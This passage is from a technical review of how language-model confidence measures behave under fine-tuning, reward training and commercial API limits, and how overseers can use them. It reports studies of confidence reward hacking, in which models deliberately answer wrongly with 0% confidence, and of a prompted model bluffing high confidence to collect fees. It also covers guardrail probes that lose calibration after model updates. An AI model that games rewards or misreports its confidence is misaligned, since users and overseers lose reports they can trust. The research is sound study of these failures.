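| GSM8K | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 112 | 50 |

The ranking improved in about two thirds of these cases, and whether it improved depended heavily on the task. In translation, it worsened in nine cases, all with Gemma 2 9B. On mathematics, only Qwen 2.5 14B improved on every score.

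Some of these changes may simply reflect the model learning to do the task. According to the paper, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned often continues the text instead of attempting the task, so a confidence score for its output may mean little. A comparison of models after one pass through the training data with fully trained ones showed 110 deteriorations, only two of them significant. Individual scores could still vary a lot during training, with PRR dropping by up to 0.29 from one pass to the next.

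In the same paper, the average token log-probability on individual test examples often rose from the first pass to the end of training while the answer got worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, this happened on 51% of examples, and the opposite happened on 12%. In an example from another test, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

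Agreement between samples tended to err in the opposite direction, decreasing on examples where the answer had improved. The paper calls these patterns relative overconfidence and relative underconfidence. They are only relative because a confidence that started too low can rise and end up about right. Exceptions included Flan-T5 on translation, where token probability fell while quality rose on 80% of examples.

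Token probability rises partly because fine-tuning makes text that resembles the training examples more probable, whether or not it is correct. On SQuAD and GSM8K, the paper found a small but significant association between a model's confidence and how similar the question was to the training data. After fine-tuning, token probabilities therefore partly measure how closely a question resembles the training data.

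### Stated confidence after learning new material

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured stated confidence before and after fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. They taught the model facts about 200 invented authors, instruction-following in Galician, or chemistry. They then tested each version on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, asking for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

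They also tried their own training method, FINCH, which takes smaller steps when the loss is high. The step size is proportional to 1/√loss, so the model changes less when the training text is most unlike what it would have written. Both methods taught the invented facts about equally well. The changes on TruthfulQA, with the Brier score multiplied by 100, were:

| New material | Accuracy, ordinary training | Brier score, ordinary training | Accuracy, FINCH | Brier score, FINCH |
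| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented authors | −13.9 | +14.7 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Galician | −7.8 | +6.2 | −4.0 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry | −5.9 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

The Brier score became worse in all six versions, but making more mistakes worsens the score even if the model states its confidence exactly as before. If the model gives every answer a confidence of c, each point of lost accuracy raises the score by 2c − 1 points. At 90% confidence, the 13.9 points of accuracy lost after learning about the authors would add 11.1 points, most of the observed 14.7-point increase. For Galician, the same calculation gives an increase of 6.2 points, which is what Prashant and colleagues measured.

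This is still a problem for an overseer, because the model's stated confidence did not fall when its accuracy did. But the fall in accuracy doesn't fully explain the FINCH results. After that training on the invented authors, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which could add at most 2.6 points to the Brier score of a model with constant confidence. The score rose by 9.1 points, so the stated confidences had probably become worse too.

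Changing fewer weights did not prevent the damage. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, raised the Brier score by 14.9 points after training on the authors and by 12.7 after training on Galician. These results come from one small model and one test, so the increases may differ in size elsewhere.

### Whether an old probe still works

A linear probe's weights stay fixed when the model changes, so the probe reads hidden states that it wasn't fitted to. If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every hidden state, the sum inside σ becomes

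w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

If fine-tuning shifts every hidden state by the same vector d, the probe's sum changes by w · d for every answer, so the probabilities change but the ranking doesn't. In the Canberra example, the probe's sum was 0.4, which gave a confidence of 0.60. If the shift adds 1, the confidence rises to σ(1.4), or 0.80, although the model may be no more accurate about Australia than before. If fine-tuning moves different hidden states in different directions, the ranking can change too. For an auxiliary head with an inner layer, even a uniform shift can change the ranking, because it can change which inner units are active.

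Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can shift a probe's scores while barely changing how it ranks prompts. They set the threshold of each harmful-prompt probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model with an updated version. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

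Fine-tuning can make a probe's rankings less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two models and tested the probes after various changes to the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and unsafe requests among similar-looking safe ones. Compressing the model's weights into fewer bits rarely affected the probes. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests and ended below 0.70 in 14%. The probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all types of change, compared with 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones.

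Part of the disagreement with Shire and Kim may arise because Duan pooled results from six layers, while their main results use one selected layer per probe. The kinds of update also differed.

In Duan's experiments, the information usually remained after the update. In a sample of 42 tests, a new probe fitted to the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though a repair only had to recover half of the loss or bring AUROC above 0.70 to count as successful.

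Refitting the probe helped less in another experiment. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information given in the prompt during a model's reinforcement learning on code. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at the end of training scored 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. Reinforcement learning may have removed some of the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

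Probes that separate true statements from false ones are closer to measuring uncertainty, and they work fairly well after fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes fitted to the base version of Mistral-7B worked on the instruction-tuned version about as well as that version's own probes. The base version's probes were 95.8% accurate on statements about cities, compared with 95.9% for the tuned version's own, and 90.2% accurate on statements about inventors, compared with 87.9%. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new truth probes at each stage of training for OLMo-3 and found that they made fewer errors after post-training, which seems to have made truth easier to read from that model's hidden states.

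These statements came from a dataset, but a correctness probe has to work on what the model itself writes. The probe's position may matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent a text's authorship. It found that probes fitted to base models kept working on the text's tokens after post-training, but worked less well at the point where the model forms its answer. Correctness probes often read the hidden state at that point.

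Correctness probes also need new labels after fine-tuning, because the old labels describe the earlier model's answers. Labels for whether a prompt is harmful can be reused, because they don't depend on the model.

Shire and Kim describe some direct evidence from a study of probes that predict the mistakes of a model that handles both images and text. Post-training mostly shifted all of a probe's scores together, which preserved their ranking but not their calibration. Recentring the scores on unlabelled inputs can correct such a shift. But the study proved that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can restore calibration after every possible update. The scores might have risen because the model improved or because its hidden states moved, and telling which requires marked answers.

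In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe for the parameters that a model fills in when it calls a software tool had an AUROC of 0.986 on its original model and 0.982 on the next version. None of these experiments tests an auxiliary head or follows a correctness probe for factual answers from a base model to a finished chatbot. Developers who depend on either won't know how fine-tuning affects it in their own model until they measure it.

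If the new training text never contains an abstention token such as [IDK], ordinary fine-tuning should gradually erase the token's signal, at least on questions like those in the new data. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the token's probability is zero, and each training step lowers its logit in proportion to the probability it still has. None of the before-and-after studies described here tracked such a token, so this prediction rests on the loss alone, and the erosion could be too slow to matter. Including some [IDK] targets in the later training data should counteract it.

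### Recalibrating with fresh answers

When fine-tuning has changed the scale of a score but not its ranking, a developer can correct the scale without touching the model. The developer collects new answers from the fine-tuned model, marks them right or wrong, and fits a simple curve from scores to probabilities. The usual curves work on the log-odds of the original confidence p, which is s = ln( p / (1 − p) ):

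temperature scaling: new confidence = σ( s / T )

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ( a · s + c )

The developer chooses the temperature T, or the Platt scaling parameters a and c, to minimize the logarithmic loss on the marked answers. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%, while Platt scaling can also move all of them up or down.

The inflated forecaster from the earlier example stated 99% and 89% for answers that were right 90% and 50% of the time. The log-odds of those stated values are 4.60 and 2.09. Platt scaling with a = 0.88 and c = −1.83 turns them into 90% and 50%, which reduces the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never moves a confidence from above 50% to 50% or below. The shifted probe in the Canberra example needs only a = 1 and c = −1.

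As long as a is positive, neither curve changes the order of the answers, so recalibration can remove the Brier score's reliability term but can't add resolution. If a fine-tuned model outputs 95% for nearly every answer, correcting that number only makes the model resemble the forecaster who always says 70%.

However, developers often apply the temperature to all of a model's logits before the softmax, rather than to a finished confidence score. This can change which of two questions has the more confident answer, as in the earlier example of logits four times as large.

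Real scores rarely fit these curves perfectly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied Platt scaling to probes that judge medical statements. Across 16 combinations of language model and writing style, the average ECE fell from 0.341 to 0.135, but ECE stayed above 0.05 in all but one combination. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any rising curve, but it lowered the average only to 0.234. The paper suggests that it overfitted the small sample.

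A single curve also can't suit groups that need different corrections. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) used probes trained on English problems to predict a model's success in other languages. The probes still ranked many of the problems usefully, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it improves a model on one subject and harms it on another. A developer would then need marked answers from each subject. If about 70% of the answers in a subject are right, estimating the model's accuracy there with a standard error of three percentage points takes roughly 230 marked answers.

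Recalibration can't repair a lost ranking, as with the old probe whose score fell to 0.714 during reinforcement learning. The developer can refit a probe or head on the same marked answers used for recalibration, but a logit-based score has no weights of its own to refit. If fine-tuning has damaged that score's ranking, the developer has to change the model's training or use a different readout.

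## When a model gains by misreporting its confidence

Fine-tuning can make a confidence measure unreliable even when the model gains nothing by misreporting, but other problems arise when it does gain. A training reward may give more points for giving up on a question than for honestly reporting 50% confidence. Training then reinforces giving up, whether or not the model aims to mislead people. A model may also misreport strategically because a false report serves a goal set by its instructions. A measure that once predicted correctness may stop doing so once developers use it as the training reward, because training can raise the measure without improving the answers.

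### Rewards for stated confidence

Using the Brier score as the reward for stated confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers, even though it is a proper scoring rule. With the sign reversed, a model that states confidence c earns −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Suppose its best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states 50% confidence, it earns −0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

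The 0% confidence is accurate, even though the answer is useless. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for accurately reporting its confidence in whatever answer it gives, but it doesn't make the model give its best answer. A model that answered every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) and a Brier score of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behavior confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

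The obvious remedy is to pay for correctness as well:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − k × (Brier score of the stated confidence)

If an answer has chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 1 this simplifies to p².

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness, k = 1 | Correctness, k = 2 |
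| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 1, an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. With k = 2, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed the version with k = 1 and proved that it favours both giving the best answer and reporting confidence honestly. Guo and colleagues used the same formula to train stated confidence.

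Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The model has no incentive to hack the reward exactly when

1. c · f′(c) + (1 − c) · g′(c) = 0 for every c,
2. f never falls and g never rises as c increases, and
3. at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

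The first two conditions ensure that an honest report earns the highest expected reward for a given answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is c, reporting slightly more than c gains as much on average from right answers as it loses from wrong ones. The third condition, together with the second, ensures that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. As c rises, the expected reward for an honest report changes at the rate f(c) − g(c), which is never negative.

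At a stated confidence of 0%, the Brier score alone gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which violates the third condition. Setting k = 2 gives the same two values, so it fails too. With k = 1, both values are 0, which just meets the condition. The logarithmic score fails because ln c has no lower limit as c approaches 0, and Damani and colleagues showed that no fixed bonus for correctness can make up for this. A developer can still use a logarithmic score by giving it a small weight and excluding the lowest confidences. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one passes, but it ignores c, so the model gains nothing by reporting its confidence honestly.

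Tan and colleagues also build safe rewards from a quiz in Kalai et al. (2026). For a threshold t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of c amounts to agreeing to answer in every quiz whose threshold is below c. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the scores over all thresholds, with any nonnegative weights, gives a reward that meets the three conditions. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly the reward with k = 1.

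### Models that learned to give up

To see whether models exploit these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified asks questions about several source texts, two of which the researchers removed at random, so some questions lack the information needed to answer them. Some of the resulting accuracies were:

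| Reward | Meets the conditions | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | yes | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | no | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | no | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | yes | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
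| Brier-log hybrid | yes | 32% | 33% | 61% | 19% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the reward with k = 2 made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the arithmetic, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is below 50%. By the end of training, models with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

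The arithmetic doesn't predict every result. On DeepMath, k = 2 destroyed accuracy even on easy problems, about half of which the model could learn to solve. The model may have started training with a much lower success rate, so that giving up earned more reward than trying before it had time to improve. Yet on the hard BigMath problems, where accuracy was also well below 50%, the same reward did almost no damage. Tan and colleagues don't settle exactly when models discover the loophole.

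A reward that satisfies all the conditions rules out a gain from deliberate failure, but it doesn't ensure that training finds the best policy. The hybrid in the last row, whose reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, satisfies them all, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 20 points lower than with the correctness reward.

Safe rewards also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. If the true chance is 60%, the reward with k = 1 takes off 0.04 for stating either 40% or 80%. The hybrid takes off 0.04 for 40% and 0.08 for 80%, so it punishes overconfidence more. In almost all the tests, models trained with rewards that punish overconfidence more were less overconfident. A developer could choose such a reward if users are harmed more by false assurance than by needless checks.

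### Correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call training with the k = 1 reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third of them with all the necessary paragraphs, a third with one missing and a third with both missing. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy for correctness alone and read its confidence in several ways:

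| Training and readout | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, second model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
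| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The copy trained for correctness was right on 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions and the RLCR model on 62.1%, so calibration barely reduced accuracy. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get the scores in the first row, with an AUROC at chance and an ECE equal to the error rate of 0.37.

On HotpotQA, the answer probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, and relabelling could correct much of its calibration error. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other question sets, where its Brier score was 0.21 and it was the only method to do better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Its ECE there was also 0.21, which is still large. Outside HotpotQA, when the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

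The results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on mathematics problems, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, while the separate classifier reached 0.78. Both had an ECE of 0.10. Starting RLCR from a model trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty also gave an AUROC of 0.78, but the resulting model's accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. Asking the copy trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without its written analysis.

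### Preference training and confident wording

These rewards all need questions with known answers. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences often use a reward model instead, a network that learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that several reward models favoured high stated confidence. They took pairs of identical responses and added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the better of two different responses had the low number, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than they did without stated confidence.

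A model trained on such a reward gains by stating high confidence for every answer. Consistent with this, models tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, spread their stated confidence over a wide range before preference training and mostly gave high values afterward. This requires no strategy from the model. Training makes confident statements more likely because they score better, as it would for any other wording the reward model scored highly.

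Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first retrains the reward model on good responses, where it should prefer the high number, and on bad ones, where it should prefer the low number. On school mathematics, this lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training and raised accuracy by 2.7. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the training reward becomes

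r + 2 × (r − average recent score) × (s − 0.5)

This adjustment also reduced overconfidence, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. For a response that scores 0.5 above average, stating 70% confidence adds 0.2 and stating 100% adds 0.5, even when 70% is accurate. The model therefore does best by stating 100% for any response likely to beat the average and 0% for any other.

### An agent that earns a fee when people rely on it

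Scoring rules assume that somebody checks the report and rewards accuracy. A commercial assistant might instead earn money whenever people use it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this case as a two-round game. In each round, a user has a task worth 1. The user can do it alone with certain success, at an effort of 0.50, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. It detects which kind of task it has and can report either figure. Delegating is better for the user when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

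The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks, and learns the outcome of a task only after delegating it. An agent that bluffs therefore earns a fee now but may lose its reputation in the second round.

Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour). A user who believes every report will attribute a failure after a report of 85% to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and keep the user's trust, while honestly reporting 15% would earn it nothing in that round.

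How much an agent should bluff depends on how much it values the fee from each of the two rounds. Suppose one failure would lose the user's trust, and the agent gives weight δ to the first fee and 1 − δ to the second. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so bluffing every time is worthwhile if δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ must be above about 0.46. Below that, the equilibrium still includes some bluffing.

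Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent in 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of δ. They told the model its true chance of success each time, so poor self-knowledge can't explain a false report. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. If half of all tasks were easy and every agent reported this way, tasks delegated after a high report would succeed just under 60% of the time, so the report would no longer justify paying the fee.

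In this experiment, the prompt included the line "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and instructed the model to choose its report to maximize its own payoff, which consisted only of fees. It also explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The result therefore shows how one model behaves when it is told to maximize a payoff that misreporting increases. It doesn't show that models misreport for gain without such instructions.

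Given those instructions, the model bluffed on only 72% of hard tasks where the theory calls for bluffing on all of them. This is probably because its payoff estimates put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68%, when the user was certain to accept. A model that understood the user better might bluff more.

The user in these experiments is a formula, so the user's losses are calculated too. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could gain from an honest agent. Even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of this loss would remain, because the agent gives the same high report for both easy and hard tasks. More capable agents would reduce the loss, but the user would still lose 36% of the gains if all the agents were strategic and of the more able type. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, and under other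 versions the 68% rose to as much as 85%.

A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Outside the game, it stated 82% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 19 percentage points. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. A system prompt that the user never sees could therefore change how often answers given with 90% confidence are right, without any further training.

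### Token confidence as the reward

Some developers reward confidence on purpose. Marked answers are expensive, and confident answers are right more often, so a model might improve by learning from its own confidence. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy, averaged over the T tokens of a response:

reward = −(1/T) Σ H(token probabilities at step t)

The reward reaches its maximum of 0 on any text if the model is certain of every token. The formula doesn't include correctness, so the reward helps only while confidence and correctness rise together.

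Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning*, tested how long accuracy keeps improving when a model is rewarded for its confidence. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, using four rewards based on token confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for passing test cases. With the entropy reward, the model reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps with the test-case reward. But accuracy then stalled or fell with all four confidence rewards, in the worst case to 9.3% by step 200.

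The responses changed more drastically, shrinking from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer by step 100, compared with 5,300 for the model trained on test cases, and becoming more repetitive. Training raised confidence in both right and wrong programs and narrowed the gap in confidence between them, so confidence predicted correctness less reliably than it did in the model trained on test cases. An overseer who relied on token probabilities would have seen the model's confidence rise even though its programs were not improving.

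The effect of a confidence reward depends on how it enters training. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), maximizing a similar measure directly made accuracy rise and then collapse, while training remained stable when the measure only determined how much weight each response received relative to others. But when Jin and colleagues used that measure as a reward in reinforcement learning on code, it produced the fall to 9.3%. The results may disagree because the models were trained on different subjects and for different lengths of time.

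The damage was also hard to undo after longer training. When Jin and colleagues switched to the test-case reward after 50 steps on the confidence reward, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when it trained on the test-case reward from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%. They recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, if at all.

### A probe as the reward

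A separate readout can also serve as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct false claims in its own long answers. The probes use attention and are more elaborate than linear ones. One finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If that probability is high, the model must choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction solved the problem, and their scores form the main part of the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

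The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from placing the corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which made it more careful afterward. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same probes and corrections made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the training.

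The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't reach its 10 points by saying less. However, Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the final results, so any consistent mistake would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

Training against a probe can make it unreliable, so Prasad and colleagues computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original model. They leave open whether this would still work under much longer training. After 360 steps, the reward probes selected corrections about equally well from the trained model's hidden states and from the frozen copy's, but this comparison comes from a single run. The probe that flags false claims was not part of the reward. On the trained model, it caught 56% to 61% of false claims, and 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false.

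Probes were also better than the model's own ratings for choosing corrections. The untrained model wrote 256 possible corrections for each false claim, and either the probes or the model's written scores from 1 to 10 determined which was best. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Only the probes were trained on labeled examples, as in other such comparisons.

The method is attractive because it is cheap. Computing the probe rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that having Gemini judge every correction would have cost about $344,000.

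### Paying separately for honesty

If admitting a fault lowers a model's reward, training discourages the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a confession reporting whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI's alignment blog compares this to an "anonymous tip line" because a model that cheated can earn a reward for reporting itself and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

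Suppose a shortcut earns 1 on the main task and an honest confession earns another 0.5. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the model would get 0.5 instead of 1, so it would do better to stay silent. With separate rewards, it gets 1.5 for confessing and 1 for hiding the shortcut. This gives the model a reason to confess but doesn't reduce the reward for taking the shortcut.

The same separation might help with stated confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model can learn to give up on answering correctly, because the reward for an accurate 0% also reinforces the wrong answer before it. If training applied the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, the model would gain nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Experiments with confessions haven't tested this, because confessions report misconduct rather than the chance of being right.

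OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept. It depends on someone being able to judge whether a confession is honest, which is feasible when a shortcut is easy to recognise once the model has pointed it out. When a confession reports no faults, checking it can be as hard as checking the original answer, and a judge who misses a fault will reward a false denial. A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model can't recognise.

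*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's normal answers, so in theory it could make those answers worse. The paper instead trains the honest reporter as a LoRA adapter, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change that answer. A probe or head on a frozen model has the same advantage. Unlike a probe, though, the adapter produces written reports, so its training needs a reward or examples that favour true reports over convincing ones.

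## What people and systems overseeing a model can obtain and act on

Training an honest reporter, a head or a probe requires control of the model. Many overseers instead pay for an online service that returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities, and they can use only the readouts that this output allows.

### What each readout requires

| Readout | Access to the model | Marked answers needed to build it | Extra computation per answer |
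| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written confidence or "I don't know" | text | none | a few tokens |
| Hedging words, scored by a second model | text | none | one run of the second model |
| Agreement between samples | text | none | one full answer per sample |
| Abstention token | text, or token probabilities; control of training | depends on the method | none |
| Probability of the answer | token probabilities | none | none |
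| P(True) | token probabilities | none | one short question |
| Auxiliary head or linear probe | hidden states or attention weights | hundreds or more | little |

The fourth column assumes that the readout already exists. Every readout also needs some marked answers for checking its calibration and setting a threshold.

Merdjanovska and colleagues counted the tokens each method used on four classification tasks. Reading the label's probability took no more tokens than asking for the label alone, while adding a written confidence took 1.7 times as many and drawing four samples took 4 times as many. The increase for written confidence was this large because a label is only a word or two. For a long answer, the proportional increase would be much smaller, but four samples would still take about four times as many tokens.

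### What commercial services return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an undated reference page that lists models up to GPT-6.1 Sol, describes an option that returns the log-probabilities of each output token and up to 20 likely alternatives. Overseers can use these to read the probability of an answer letter. P(True) works only if both "True" and "False" are among the 20, and entropy can only be approximated because the other tokens' probabilities are missing.

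The option to return token probabilities doesn't work while a model reasons. OpenAI's undated *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but the probability then belongs to an answer given without reasoning, which may not be the answer the overseer wants to use. Other settings can also interfere. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted confidences for class labels got an empty list whenever the request also fixed the output format.

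Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude. The page is undated but lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns that field empty. It also gives only one answer per request, so an overseer who wants ten samples must send the question ten times. The page covers only this layer, but Merdjanovska and colleagues (July 2026) also name Claude among the services that don't return token probabilities.

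In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. An undated reply to J_Kvt in a Google developer forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, confirms that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this is intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests which had worked until that day now produced an error. An overseer who had built a threshold on those probabilities would have been unable to use it from that day.

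Developers also now have less control over drawing extra samples. According to Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, an undated guide to configuring Gemini, the latest general-purpose models no longer let developers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, or request several candidate answers at once. Developers can still get more samples by repeating the question.

Open weights avoid most of these limits. According to a reply in *Add scores output from TGI*, an undated thread about software for serving open models, the software can return the log-probability of each output token and the most likely alternatives on request. It doesn't normally return all the logits. It can also score the tokens of the prompt if the operator enables this at launch, which lets an overseer measure the probability the model assigns to an answer someone else wrote. Overseers can get hidden states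 by running the model in their own code.

Customers who use GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini 3 must therefore rely mostly on readouts based on text. The companies that run these models can read everything in the table, so they can monitor them in ways that customers can't reproduce.

### Comparing measures that need no hidden states

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (May 2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues compared three measures of uncertainty that need only one answer and no hidden states. They gave 80 models MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions and recorded the average token probability of each response, the confidence the model stated as a number, and its use of hedging words such as "probably". Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedging. The commercial models in the study, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3 and Grok 3, are now several generations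 old. Tests of newer commercial models, such as those by Zong and colleagues and by Kumaran, cover far fewer models.

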